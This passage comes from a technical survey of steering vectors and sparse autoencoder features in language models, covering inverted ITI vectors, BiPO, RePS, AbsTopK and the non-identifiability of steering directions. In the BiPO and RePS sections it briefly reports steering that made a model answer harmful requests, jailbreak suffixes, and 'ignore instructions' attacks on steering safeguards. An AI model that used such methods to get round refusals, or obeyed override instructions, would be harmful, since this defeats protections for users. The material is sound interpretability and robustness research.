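where r⁺ is the head's output on a random text with the concept and r⁻ is its output on a random text without it. If the projections are 3 and 5 with the concept and 1 and 4 without it, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

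Torop and colleagues call a vector inverted if it has a high AUC but adding it reliably suppresses the concept and subtracting it promotes the concept. A regular vector has a high AUC and the expected effect. They searched for both kinds as follows:

1. Take every head with an AUC of at least 0.85 on multiple-choice answers, or 0.80 for truthfulness.
2. Steer each head separately with more than 40 coefficients between −200 and 200, and measure how strongly the model favours the answer that shows the concept.
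3. Discard coefficients that increase invalid answers or make the model pick the same option more than 80% of the time.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the coefficient and the score. It must be at most −0.5 for an inverted vector and at least 0.5 for a regular one.
5. For each model and concept, keep the three vectors of each kind with the largest effects.

The effect of an inverted vector is the highest score at any negative coefficient minus the lowest score at any positive one. The search covered 15 combinations of model and concept and produced 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors. Torop and colleagues then measured the vectors again on new questions, and many of the inverted ones still had large effects and strongly negative correlations.

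One of the clearest cases is a head in Qwen that detects wealth-seeking with an AUC of 0.97. The rank correlation between the coefficient and the wealth-seeking score was −1, so every increase in the coefficient lowered the score, with an effect of 0.5. Someone who chose this head for its high AUC and subtracted its vector to suppress wealth-seeking would have increased it.

The inverted vectors detect the concept well but have the reverse effect on average. Researchers have also reported reversed responses for single prompts, but those mostly occur with vectors of low discriminability. Because the inverted vectors reverse the effect consistently, changing their sign makes them usable.

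A small example shows how such a vector could arise. Let x be the amount of wealth-seeking in a text, and let a head output y = x. If later layers compute 3x − y, the result is 2x, which rises with wealth-seeking. The head's output detects the concept perfectly, but adding 1 to y alone lowers the result by 1, because the head partly cancels a signal that reaches the later layers by another route. Models do contain heads of this kind. McDougall and colleagues found heads that suppress repeated words, and Wang found heads that suppress correct labels. Torop and colleagues did not test whether the inverted vectors come from such heads.

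Where the researchers read and steer could also matter. They computed the vectors at the end of texts that already contain an answer, but the model chooses its answer at the end of the question. A direction that marks an answer already in the text might have a different effect when applied before the model answers.

### Predicting the sign from later heads

The sign of a single vector can be found by trying both, but ITI may steer 128 heads at once, and testing each of them on generated text is slow. Torop and colleagues looked for a faster test, using later heads that also detect the concept. The steered head itself can't be used for this, because adding αv to its output always raises its projection on v, by α times the squared length of v, whether or not v is inverted.

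For each later head, they measured the average change in its projection on its own concept vector and divided it by the standard deviation of that projection across questions. Suppose the standard deviation is 2. If a coefficient of 1 lowers the projection by 1 on average and a coefficient of 2 lowers it by 2, the normalised changes are −0.5 and −1, so the slope against the coefficient is −0.5. The "spoof score" is the average slope over all the later heads that detect the concept well. A positive score means steering makes these heads respond as if the concept were present, and a negative score means they respond as if it were absent.

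This score separated the 45 inverted vectors from the 45 regular ones with an AUC of 0.91. Calling a vector inverted when its score was negative gave the right answer 81% of the time. Among the 36 vectors with the strongest and most consistent effects, the AUC was 0.99. The test needs no generated text, so one coefficient for corrigibility took 2 to 4 seconds, compared with 93 to 170 seconds for generating the steered answers. Torop and colleagues regard the score as a symptom of inversion rather than an explanation of it.

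They then used it to correct ITI by reversing the vector of every selected head with a negative score. They compared this version with plain ITI by promoting and suppressing each of the five concepts in each of the three models, with GPT-4.1 mini judging the written answers. Reversing the vectors improved the result in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all in Qwen.

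For truthfulness in Gemma, the unsteered model scored 0.71. Plain ITI left the score at 0.71 when it was supposed to raise it, and raised it to 0.75 when it was supposed to lower it. With the signs corrected, steering raised the score to 0.82 and lowered it to 0.65. The chosen coefficients are also consistent with sign errors in plain ITI. In 6 of the 30 experiments, the search for the best setting of plain ITI selected the weakest coefficient available, 0.25, which suggests that stronger steering gave no benefit. The search never selected that coefficient for the corrected version.

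These results show that inverted vectors exist for all 15 combinations of model and concept, but not how common they are. For each combination, the search kept the three vectors with the largest reversed effects, so it would have produced 45 whether 2% or 40% of the heads that detect a concept had inverted vectors. Plain ITI selects heads by AUC alone, so the gains from flipping are indirect evidence that inverted vectors are common enough to matter. The test's 81% accuracy was measured on vectors with clear effects, and it may be lower on heads whose effects are weak or mixed.

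### BiPO

Since a vector that detects a behaviour may not promote it when added or suppress it when subtracted, one can instead train a vector for its effect on the output. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did this with Bi-directional Preference Optimization (BiPO) in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. They were responding to a weakness in vectors computed by contrasting answers to multiple-choice questions. In one question, the model could claim buried gold for itself (A) or report it to the authorities (B). When the researchers put "(A)" after the question and added the wealth-seeking vector, Llama-2-7b-chat went on to advise against claiming the gold. The hidden state at "(A)" therefore need not represent a willingness to act on that answer.

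BiPO uses questions q with two full responses, r_T showing the target behaviour and r_O showing its opposite. Adding v to the hidden states at one layer changes the probability of both. The gain of the target over the opposite is

m(v) = log[P(r_T | q, v) / P(r_T | q)] − log[P(r_O | q, v) / P(r_O | q)]

where the probabilities without v are those of the unsteered model. Training starts from v = 0. At each step, the program draws a sign d, either +1 or −1, and adjusts v to reduce

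−log σ(dβ m(dv))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β controls how far the steered model may depart from the original. With d = +1, the loss falls as v makes the target response more probable relative to the opposite one. With d = −1, it falls as −v does the reverse.

Training on both signs adds nothing for very small vectors, because m is approximately linear in that range, so m(−v) = −m(v) and the two losses are equal. The second sign matters when the model responds unequally to adding and subtracting the vector. For example, with β = 1, if adding v gives the target a gain of 3 and subtracting it gives the opposite a gain of 1, the average loss is 0.18. A vector with a gain of 2 in both directions has an average loss of 0.13, so training pushes towards the symmetric vector even though the total gain is the same.

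Cao and colleagues asked Llama-2-7b-chat whether it would want to be President of the United States. The unsteered model said it would not aspire to the role. With a steering coefficient of +2, the model said it definitely wanted the job, and at −2 it argued that wanting the job was not a good idea. The answer at −2 goes further than lacking ambition, as one would expect from a vector trained on responses that reject power. The table gives GPT-4's average ratings, from 1 to 4, of how strongly responses showed three behaviours.

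| Coefficient | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 1.20 | 1.67 | 2.38 |
| Wealth-seeking | 1.25 | 1.46 | 1.89 |
| Accepting less helpful, harmless and honest goals | 1.30 | 1.50 | 1.62 |

Promotion raises the power-seeking rating by 0.71 and suppression lowers it by 0.47, but suppression has the larger effect relative to the available range. The rating could rise by as much as 2.33 and fall by at most 0.67, so promotion covers 30% of the possible change and suppression covers 70%. Because the lowest possible rating is 1, the scale also leaves little room to distinguish a model that lacks a behaviour from one that argues against it.

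The BiPO vector also worked in both directions on harmful requests. Adding it raised the share of these requests that the model answered from 0% to 73%, while adding a CAA vector left the share at 0%. When the requests ended in text designed to defeat the model's safeguards, the unsteered model answered 16% of them. Subtracting the BiPO vector lowered this to 0%, while subtracting the CAA vector left it at 16%. CAA involves no training on responses, so these comparisons do not show whether BiPO did better because it was trained on both signs or because it was trained at all.

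BiPO suits behaviours for which people can write both poles. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* is one application.

This 2025 paper trained 32 vectors for Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, using responses that seek a relationship with the user as one pole and responses that avoid one as the other. Middle layers gave the best control.

### Reference-free Preference Steering

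Many concepts have no opposite to write examples of. In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) worked with concepts such as "terms related to apple trees", for which the natural alternative is an ordinary response. They argue that BiPO's comparison with the unsteered model constrains the vector, because that model is very unlikely to mention apple trees in an answer about programming. Their method, Reference-free Preference Steering (RePS), drops the comparison and treats the two directions differently.

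Let y_c be a response with the concept and y an ordinary response to the same instruction x, with lengths |y_c| and |y| in tokens. For promotion, RePS adds a positive multiple of the vector w and computes

Δ⁺ = (β⁺/|y_c|) log P(y_c | x, add w) − (1/|y|) log P(y | x, add w)

For suppression, it removes w and reverses the preference:

Δ⁻ = (β⁻/|y|) log P(y | x, remove w) − (1/|y_c|) log P(y_c | x, remove w)

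Training minimises −log σ(Δ⁺) − log σ(Δ⁻). The weights β⁺ and β⁻ are at least 1, and grow when the unsteered model finds the preferred response much less probable than the other one. To remove w, the method replaces h with

h' = h − (max(h · w, 0)/|w|²) w

BiPO trains the negative direction of its steering vector to produce the opposite behaviour, whereas RePS trains its negative side to produce none of the behaviour. RePS does this by removing any positive component of the state along the vector w and leaving a negative component unchanged. For example, with w = (2, 0), the state (3, 1) becomes (0, 1), while (−3, 1) stays as it is.

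Wu and colleagues tested the vectors on concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering. A language model graded each output from 0 to 2 on how well it expressed the concept, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three grades. For suppression, they replaced the concept grade with 2 minus that grade. For comparison, they also tested vectors trained only to make responses with the concept more probable ("concept only") and written instructions to the model ("prompt").

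| | Gemma 2 2B, layer 10 | Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion, RePS | 0.756 | 0.892 | 1.230 | 1.269 |
| Promotion, concept only | 0.663 | 0.788 | 1.219 | 1.228 |
| Promotion, BiPO | 0.199 | 0.217 | – | – |
| Promotion, prompt | 0.698 | 1.075 | 1.486 | 1.547 |
| Suppression, RePS | 1.205 | 1.100 | 1.035 | 1.031 |
| Suppression, concept only | 1.211 | 1.154 | 0.912 | 0.940 |
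| Suppression, prompt | 1.397 | 1.447 | 1.297 | 1.258 |

RePS promoted concepts better than the other trained vectors, but prompts outperformed it in all but the smallest model. BiPO's low scores do not contradict the results of Cao and colleagues, who steered attitudes that a model can express in an ordinary answer rather than asking it to insert unrelated topics.

The suppression scores are weaker evidence for training on both sides. In the Gemma 2 models, subtracting a vector trained only to produce a concept suppressed that concept slightly better than subtracting a RePS vector. RePS did better only in the two Gemma 3 models. The researchers also suppressed concepts at test time with negative coefficients, not with the removal step that RePS uses in training, so the scores don't show how well that step works by itself. The scores also measure the absence of a concept, so even a perfect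 score wouldn't show that the model had produced an opposite.

Subtraction had a clearer advantage when users tried to undo the suppression by telling the model to ignore its instructions. In a test with 20 rules, subtracting the RePS vector in Gemma 3 12B scored 0.870, compared with 0.427 for an instruction placed before the user's message and 0.171 for one placed after it. In the 27B model, the scores were 0.734, 0.275 and 0.135. Wu and colleagues suggest that larger models are more vulnerable to this attack because they follow instructions better, including the user's instruction to ignore the earlier ones.

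## Opposites in the features of sparse autoencoders

A researcher who builds an antonym axis or a contrast vector starts from a concept, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions from hidden states, and people or other models name them afterwards. In a test on 20 antonym pairs, the learned features for the two words in a pair did not point in opposite directions, although one might expect them to if a model represents happy and sad as two ends of one axis.

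### How a sparse autoencoder works

An encoder turns a hidden state h into a list z of feature values, and a decoder rebuilds the hidden state from that list:

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The matrices W and the constant vectors b are learned. The function σ outputs no negative values and sets most values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature, so the rebuilt state ĥ is b_dec plus the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value.

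Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + αR(z)

where R(z) is a penalty on active features and α sets its weight. The simplest version uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and penalises the sum of the feature values. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the k largest values and needs no penalty. A JumpReLU autoencoder sets every value below a learned threshold to zero.

More active features give a more accurate copy but a longer description. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features on hidden states from GPT-2. The copy accounted for 86.2% of the variance in the hidden states with 32 active features per token, and 90.2% with 80.

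### Why one axis becomes two features

A feature whose value cannot be negative can push the reconstruction only one way along its direction, so covering both ends of an axis takes two features. The obvious choice is one feature along d and another along −d, but training may not produce this pair.

In an earlier example, joyful stories had an average hidden state of (1, 3) and sad stories one of (−1, 3), where the second coordinate stood for what emotional stories share. Suppose all other text is at (0, 0) and b_dec is zero. Three feature directions can rebuild these states: (1, 0) for joy, (−1, 0) for sadness and (0, 1) for emotion in general. A joyful story then needs two active features, with values of 1 and 3. Two directions are also enough if one points toward (1, 3) and the other toward (−1, 3), in which case a joyful story needs only one active feature, with a value of √10, or about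 3.16.

Both sets reconstruct the states exactly, but the second has fewer active features and a smaller sum of values (3.16 instead of 4), so the penalty favours it. Its "joy" and "sadness" directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8. The encoder can still distinguish them by detecting joy from a positive first coordinate and sadness from a negative one. In this example, the opposition appears in the encoder and not in the decoder. If nearly all the text were emotional, b_dec could supply the shared (0, 3), and the two decoder directions would be exact opposites.

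### Antonym features in Gemma Scope

A blog post describes a direct test on Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. The author searched the machine-written descriptions of the 2B model's features for 20 pairs with opposite meanings, at layer 10 and again at layer 20. The author included every feature found for each meaning, then measured cosine similarities between the two sides of each pair, separately for encoder and decoder directions, and compared them with those of 20 random pairs of features.

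The average cosine for antonyms was close to the average for random pairs in both layers and both matrices. To check that the method could detect a relationship, the study also compared each feature's encoder direction with its own decoder direction. Those cosines averaged between 0.72 and 0.76.

The post also reports a search through all pairs of decoder directions for the most opposed ones. These are the top two in each layer:

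| Layer | Cosine | One feature's description | The other's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.991 | "Great" in phrases or titles | questions and conversions about measurements |
| 10 | −0.962 | sports injuries | celestial bodies and their influence on life |
| 20 | −0.992 | the beginning of a text | technical jargon and programming terms |
| 20 | −0.990 | the beginning of a document | verbs, often medical or technical |

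Cosines this far from zero are not due to chance, even as the most extreme values among many millions of pairs. The feature descriptions are less reliable. The most similar pair in layer 10 had a cosine of 0.92, yet one description was about weather and the other about scientific terminology. Two features with almost the same decoder direction change the hidden state in almost the same way, so at least one of these descriptions probably fails to describe what its feature does, and the descriptions of the opposed pairs may be no more accurate.

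Gerasimov and colleagues give another reason to distrust such descriptions. They trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 model with random weights, which had learned nothing about language, and the features still scored well on a standard test of automatic descriptions. The antonym test shows that features with opposite names need not have opposite directions, but it is small and covers one model family, so it can't establish how often they do.

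### Steering with "happy" and "sad"

The same post describes a small steering experiment at layer 20 with the decoder directions of a "happy" and a "sad" feature. The prompt was "How are you?", and GPT-4o compared 20 responses per condition with unsteered ones. The last column counts responses that GPT-4o described as going from one emotion to the other.

| Vector added | Happier | Sadder | No change | From one to the other |
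|---|---|---|---|---|
| happy | 7 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| sad | 2 | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| −happy | 3 | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| −sad | 3 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| happy + sad | 5 | 2 | 11 | 2 |
| sad − happy | 0 | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| happy − sad | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

(The published counts for the last row add up to 19.)

Reversing either feature mostly left the response unchanged. With sadness, as with the Golden Gate Bridge axis, there was usually nothing to remove, since most replies to "How are you?" aren't sad.

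Steering with the difference between the two features produced 12 sadder responses, compared with 8 for a single feature, and 11 happier ones, compared with 7, but gaps of four responses out of 20 can easily arise by chance. The difference vector also steers more strongly because it is longer. If the two directions have length 1 and are nearly orthogonal, like the average antonym pair in the test, their difference has a length of about 1.41. A fair comparison would scale all the vectors to the same length. The post also doesn't report how often GPT-4o would call an unsteered response happier or sadder than the others, so the three "happier" responses after subtracting "happy" may be noise in the grading.

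### Opposite directions save space

The unrelated pairs at −0.99 have a possible explanation in the way networks store more features than they have dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks to compress a list of feature values x and recover it:

h = Wx

x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

If two features share a single dimension, with W = (1, −1) and b = 0, they point in opposite directions.

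- If only the first feature is active, x = (1, 0) gives h = 1. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives (1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (1, 0), which is correct.
- If only the second is active, x = (0, 1) gives h = −1, then (−1, 1), then (0, 1), which is also correct.
- If both are active, h = 0 and the network recovers (0, 0), so it loses both.

The arrangement works because ReLU removes the negative interference that one feature causes in the other, though it would not remove positive interference. In a linear network, interference of either sign adds to the error, and Elhage and colleagues show that such a network never benefits from storing more features than it has dimensions.

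Representing two features by opposite directions causes errors only when both are active, so it is useful if that is rare. If each feature is inactive 80% of the time, independently of the other, exactly one is active 32% of the time and both are active 4% of the time. In an experiment with five features and two dimensions, when all five features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was inactive 80% of the time, it stored four, as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, in the shape of a pentagon.

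The features in this experiment were random numbers, so no two of them could be opposite in meaning. In a language model, features for recipes and Java code could point in opposite directions because they rarely occur together. Features for happy and sad could too, so the angle alone would not distinguish the two pairs. A cosine near −1 therefore doesn't prove that two directions have opposite meanings. The authors doubt how far the regular shapes carry over to real networks, and nobody has shown that packing produced the pairs in Gemma Scope.

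Packing can also mislead someone who checks an autoencoder against known features. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a toy model in which features 1 and 8 had a cosine of −0.9998. The autoencoder learned one direction for the pair. Ignoring sign, that direction matched both features almost perfectly, so both counted as recovered. But the learned direction was active on every example of feature 1 and none of feature 8, and removing it had no effect specific to feature 8.

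### AbsTopK

If requiring non-negative values splits an axis into two features, allowing negative values might let one feature represent both directions. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025) showed in *AbsTopK* that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK each correspond to one step of a standard algorithm for sparse approximation, with an added rule that no value may be negative. Their AbsTopK function drops this rule and keeps the k values furthest from zero, with their signs, whereas TopK keeps the k largest values. For the encoder output (3, −5, 1, −2) and k = 2, TopK gives (3, 0, 1, 0) and AbsTopK gives (3, −5, 0, 0).

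The paper gives only one example of a feature that represents both ends of a concept. In pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", that feature had positive values for "man" and negative values for "woman". The paper doesn't count how many features behave this way.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders on GPT-2 Small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. AbsTopK reconstructed the hidden states more accurately at most levels of sparsity. For steering, they also compared it with the difference between class averages, which had outperformed autoencoder features in earlier work. Each cell of the table gives the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, followed by the score on HarmBench, a safety test where they treat higher scores as better.

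| | No steering | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, layer 18 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.0 / 79.1 | 75.2 / 78.2 | 75.9 / 81.3 | 75.8 / 80.6 |
| Qwen3 4B, layer 20 | 77.3 / 17.0 | 75.7 / 78.5 | 75.0 / 77.0 | 76.4 / 79.0 | 76.4 / 80.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.8 / 69.5 | 49.1 / 69.8 | 51.3 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 70.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 16 | 52.2 / 19.0 | 48.2 / 69.8 | 48.5 / 70.2 | 51.0 / 71.7 | 50.8 / 72.0 |

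AbsTopK beat the other two autoencoders in every row. It roughly tied with the difference of averages, which was slightly ahead on safety in three rows and never ahead on general knowledge. But the table covers steering only towards safer answers, so it doesn't show that a negative push on the same feature would produce the opposite behaviour, as signed values are supposed to allow.

Zhu and colleagues also claim an advantage for AbsTopK across a set of tests of feature quality, but in their own figures it trails at least one rival on several of them. It leads in all eight combinations of model and layer on two tests. The first measures how well removing features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as gender when the task is to identify a profession. The second measures whether removing the features for one class leaves the classifiers for other classes intact.

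### Sign-aware gated autoencoders

*Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) leaves out those two tests because a 2026 audit had questioned their reliability. Its design starts from the gated autoencoder, which uses one calculation to determine whether a feature is active and another to determine how large its value is. The sparsity penalty acts only on the first, so it doesn't shrink the values of active features.

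For a feature with decoder direction d, let t = d · (h − b_dec). The feature's value a is

a = ReLU(g⁺t + b) if αt + β > δ⁺

a = −ReLU(−g⁻t + b) if αt + β < −δ⁻

a = 0 otherwise

where all the constants are learned. With both thresholds δ at 0.5, α and both gains g at 1, and β and b at 0, a projection of 2 gives a value of 2, a projection of −2 gives −2, and a projection of 0.3 gives 0. The thresholds determine whether the feature is active but are not subtracted from its value. Separate gains for the two sides turned out to be unnecessary, and Wieciech and colleagues recommend a version with one gain and one threshold.

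One signed feature can replace two opposite ones. If a share p of the features in a model come in exact opposite pairs, a signed autoencoder needs only H(1 − p/2) features where an ordinary one needs H. To test this, the team trained signed autoencoders with 16,384 features and ordinary gated ones with 32,768 on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B. In each model they used the output of a feed-forward network, the output of an attention layer and the hidden state. With 64 active features per token, the signed autoencoders explained between 0.8 percentage points less and 2.2 points more of the variance than the ordinary ones. The gains came from the feed-forward outputs. On hidden states, where most steering takes place, the two were practically equal.

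The comparison is somewhat biased toward the signed autoencoder, because many features of the larger autoencoder were "dead", meaning that they were never active. On the feed-forward output of Pythia-1B, 74% of them were dead, which left fewer than 9,000 in use. When the autoencoders were the same size, the signed one explained 74.1% of the variance in that output, the gated one 71.1% and AbsTopK 66.6%. The full-size signed autoencoder sometimes reconstructed the hidden states of SmolLM3-3B worse than a constant vector would. Resetting the thresholds of dead features during training prevented this.

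The team ran a blind audit to test whether the two signs have opposite meanings, since good reconstruction doesn't establish this. They sampled 150 features that took both positive and negative values and collected 12 text passages for each sign. Two language models, which did not know where the passages came from, described each side and then judged how the sides were related. Among the 135 features on which the judges agreed, only two (1.5%) had sides with opposite meanings, compared with 0% of randomly paired sides, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sides were unrelated in 64% of cases, compared with 65% for random pairs, 59% for AbsTopK features and 63% for pairs of gated features with nearly opposite directions.

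One of the rare exceptions had concrete, countable nouns on one side and abstract plural nouns on the other. The judges could recognize opposites, since both correctly identified all four clear examples that the team had planted. But their agreement was moderate, and both judges could at least partly interpret both sides of only 36% of the features. Because opposites were rare, the "man" and "woman" feature may be an exception too, although the audit covered different models.

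The training objective explains this result. It rewards compression, so it favors pairing features that seldom occur together, whatever they mean. Exact opposites can share a direction without loss. If two equally important features never occur together and their cosine c is zero or negative, the best single direction loses a share (1 + c)/2 of their squared length. That is 5% for a cosine of −0.9 and half for features at right angles. An autoencoder with too few directions to represent every feature separately may pair features despite such losses.

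The two signs had opposite effects on the output, even without opposite meanings. The team set a feature to a high positive value and then to a strongly negative one, and measured how each change shifted the log-probability of every word in the vocabulary. They scored how opposite the two sets of shifts were from −1 to 1, where 1 means that every word made more likely by one change was made proportionally less likely by the other. Signed features averaged 0.83, and AbsTopK features scored similarly. Random directions of the same length scored between −0.49 and −0.35, because pushing either way damaged the output in similar ways.

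Pairs of gated features with nearly opposite directions also had negative scores, from −0.71 to −0.38. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair does not act as one axis, whereas a signed feature does. But adding a vector along −d is the same as subtracting one along d, so a pair with exactly opposite directions and equal pushes would have scored the same as a signed feature. The gap must therefore come from directions that were not exactly opposite or from unequal pushes, not from having two features.

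### Do the same features come back?

A coordinate system built from learned features would be of little use if retraining the autoencoder produced different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in the random seed used to set their starting weights. When they trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on a feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. ReLU autoencoders were more stable than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating learned features as a useful way to break up the space rather than as a complete list of what the model uses.

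To measure the stability of each feature, Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2. They counted a feature as present in another run if some feature in that run had a cosine of at least 0.7 with it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures are higher than those of Paulo and Belrose but do not contradict them, because the two studies differ in the model, the number of features and the part of the network.

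Greater stability came with less accurate reconstruction. A ReLU autoencoder with about as many active features had 81% stable features and only 0.3% unstable ones, but its reconstruction explained 83.3% of the variance instead of 89.2%. With longer training, the share of unstable features in the TopK autoencoders fell, then levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

The unstable features were active less often and mostly responded to surface details such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them from the copy changed GPT-2's predictions far less than removing stable ones, even when the team removed four times as many. Their individual directions differed between runs, but the unstable features from one run together spanned nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they were not pure noise.

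To show how this can happen, the team generated synthetic data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features confined to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. The 20 features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, because many different sets of directions describe the same plane about equally well. Sparsity, which had narrowed the choice of directions for the other features, could not settle it for these 20. Yao and colleagues described this limitation.

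Leask and colleagues, as cited by Gerasimov and colleagues, found that an autoencoder's features also change with the number of features it has. Wieciech and colleagues add that larger autoencoders can reveal new features, and that some features break down into combinations of others. A single "sad" feature might therefore become several in a larger autoencoder, each at a different angle to the "happy" feature.

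One remedy is to pool the features from several runs and keep those that recur most often. Gerasimov and colleagues built new autoencoders this way, and after brief additional training these explained almost as much variance as ordinary ones. For signed features, the matching rule would have to count d and −d as the same axis, because two runs could learn that axis with opposite signs. A value of −5 along d describes the same state as a value of 5 along −d.

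## Different directions that produce the same behaviour

Two steering vectors can be orthogonal and still change a model's output in the same way. Suppose a hidden state has three entries and the output depends only on h₁ + h₂. The vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) are orthogonal, but adding either one raises the sum by 1. Adding (0.5, 0.5, 0) or (1, 0, 7) has the same effect.

Suppose that in ordinary text the concept changes only h₁, while h₂ stays constant. The model then represents the concept along (1, 0, 0), although steering along (0, 1, 0) has the same effect on the output. Someone who looks only at the output can't tell the two directions apart. Successful steering therefore shows that later layers respond to a direction, but the model may never use that direction without steering.

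### Searching for steering vectors without examples

Contrast vectors require texts that show a chosen concept. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* describes a search that needs no concept in advance:

1. Choose a prompt, an early layer and a later layer.
2. Add a random vector of fixed length to the hidden states at the early layer.
3. Use gradients to adjust the vector, keeping its length fixed, so that the hidden states at the later layer move as far as possible from their unsteered values.
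4. Repeat from a new random start. Optionally, require each new vector to be orthogonal to the earlier ones.
5. Read the steered text to find out what each vector does.

The vector's length has to suit the model. Very short vectors change nothing and very long ones produce gibberish, but for most prompts a length in between gave fluent, different answers. Random vectors of that length usually just rephrased the original answer, if they changed it at all. One learned vector, trained on a single arithmetic prompt, made Qwen-1.8B-Base reason step by step and raised its accuracy on similar problems from 11% to 63%.

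The author argues that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must matter to the model's computation. The orthogonality constraint in step 4 helped the search find a wider range of behaviours. This is what we would expect if different behaviours lie along different directions, but it does not show that each behaviour has only one direction.

### More than 800 vectors for writing code

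A follow-up blog post from 2024 started with a vector from such a search that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python code. The vector had length 7 and was applied at layer 8. The author trained a new vector to produce the same average hidden state at layer 16, and after each training step removed any component along the vectors already found. Hidden states in this model have 2,048 entries, so at most 2,048 vectors can be orthogonal to each other.

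The search produced 1,558 vectors before their lengths fell to zero. Vectors numbered up to the late 800s generally made the model write code, mostly in Python but sometimes in other languages such as JavaScript. Later vectors mostly did not. The author reports that the effect carried over to other prompts.

The new vectors were about 20 long, almost three times the length of the original, and they produced no code when shortened to 7. But the search didn't penalize length, so shorter vectors that produce code may exist.

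If the effect is linear, there is a limit on how well so many vectors can align with the direction responsible for it. Let r be a unit vector such that the model's tendency to write code depends only on h · r. Let u₁, …, uₙ be orthogonal unit vectors that each have the same dot product c with r. The squared projections of r onto orthogonal directions cannot add up to more than its squared length, so

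nc² ≤ 1, which gives c ≤ 1/√n

The limit is 0.71 for n = 2, which (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) reach in the opening example, and 0.035 for n = 800. A random direction in 2,048 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.022 with r, so a code vector would be only slightly better aligned with r than a random vector.

A push of length 20 along such a vector moves the hidden state by at most 0.7 along r, so a push of length 0.7 along r itself could have the same effect. About one random vector in 18 would have a cosine of at least 0.035 with r. At length 20, these vectors should push the model towards code too, unless their other components disrupt the text.

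### Shared component, several readouts or nonlinearity

The average of 20 vectors did not produce code, and the average of two did so only some of the time. These results are evidence against one reader's suggestion, in the discussion of the post, that all the vectors share a weak component along a single code direction r, as in the calculation above. If they did, averaging would preserve the projection on r and shrink the unrelated components, so the average should still produce code.

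Another reader pointed out that averaging n orthogonal vectors of equal length divides the length by √n, so the average of 20 vectors of length 20 is only about 4.5 long. When the author multiplied the averages by √n to restore their length, the rescaled vectors produced code again. This rules out a purely linear effect on one readout, because the unscaled average would then have worked too.

A nonlinear response could explain both results. Suppose later layers respond to the sum of the squares of 800 coordinates, and each code vector lies along one of them. A vector of length 20 along one coordinate gives a sum of 400. The average of 20 such vectors has an entry of 1 in each of 20 coordinates, so its sum is only 20. Multiplying the average by √20 brings the sum back to 400. Shortening a single vector to length 7 gives 49, which may be too little. The original vector, which worked at length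 7, would need a separate explanation. This account predicts that subtracting a code vector has the same effect as adding it, which would be easy to test.

Each vector may also produce code by raising the probability of a different opening token. Once an answer begins with a word such as "class", it is likely to continue as code. Adding a little of each vector would then not raise any one token's probability enough to start code, although this explanation does not by itself predict that the rescaled averages would work.

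The author considered two further explanations. Models might store common features redundantly, so that coding has many directions of its own. If so, rarer behaviours should have fewer vectors, but the author later counted about 800 for setting science problems as well. The vectors might instead push hidden states into regions they never reach in ordinary use. The vectors' length fits this explanation, although their success on other prompts counts somewhat against it. The author did not think any explanation was fully correct.

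### The null-space argument

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour can never single out one steering vector. For a small push αv, the change in the model's logits is approximately

change in logits ≈ αJv

where J is the Jacobian, a matrix that records how strongly each logit responds to each entry of the hidden state. The null space of J contains every vector v₀ with Jv₀ = 0. Since J(v + v₀) = Jv, adding v₀ to a steering vector does not change its approximate effect. If the null space contains any vector besides zero, infinitely many steering vectors have the same effect.

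In the opening example, J is the row (1, 1, 0). Its null space contains (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0), and the second is the difference between the two equivalent steering vectors.

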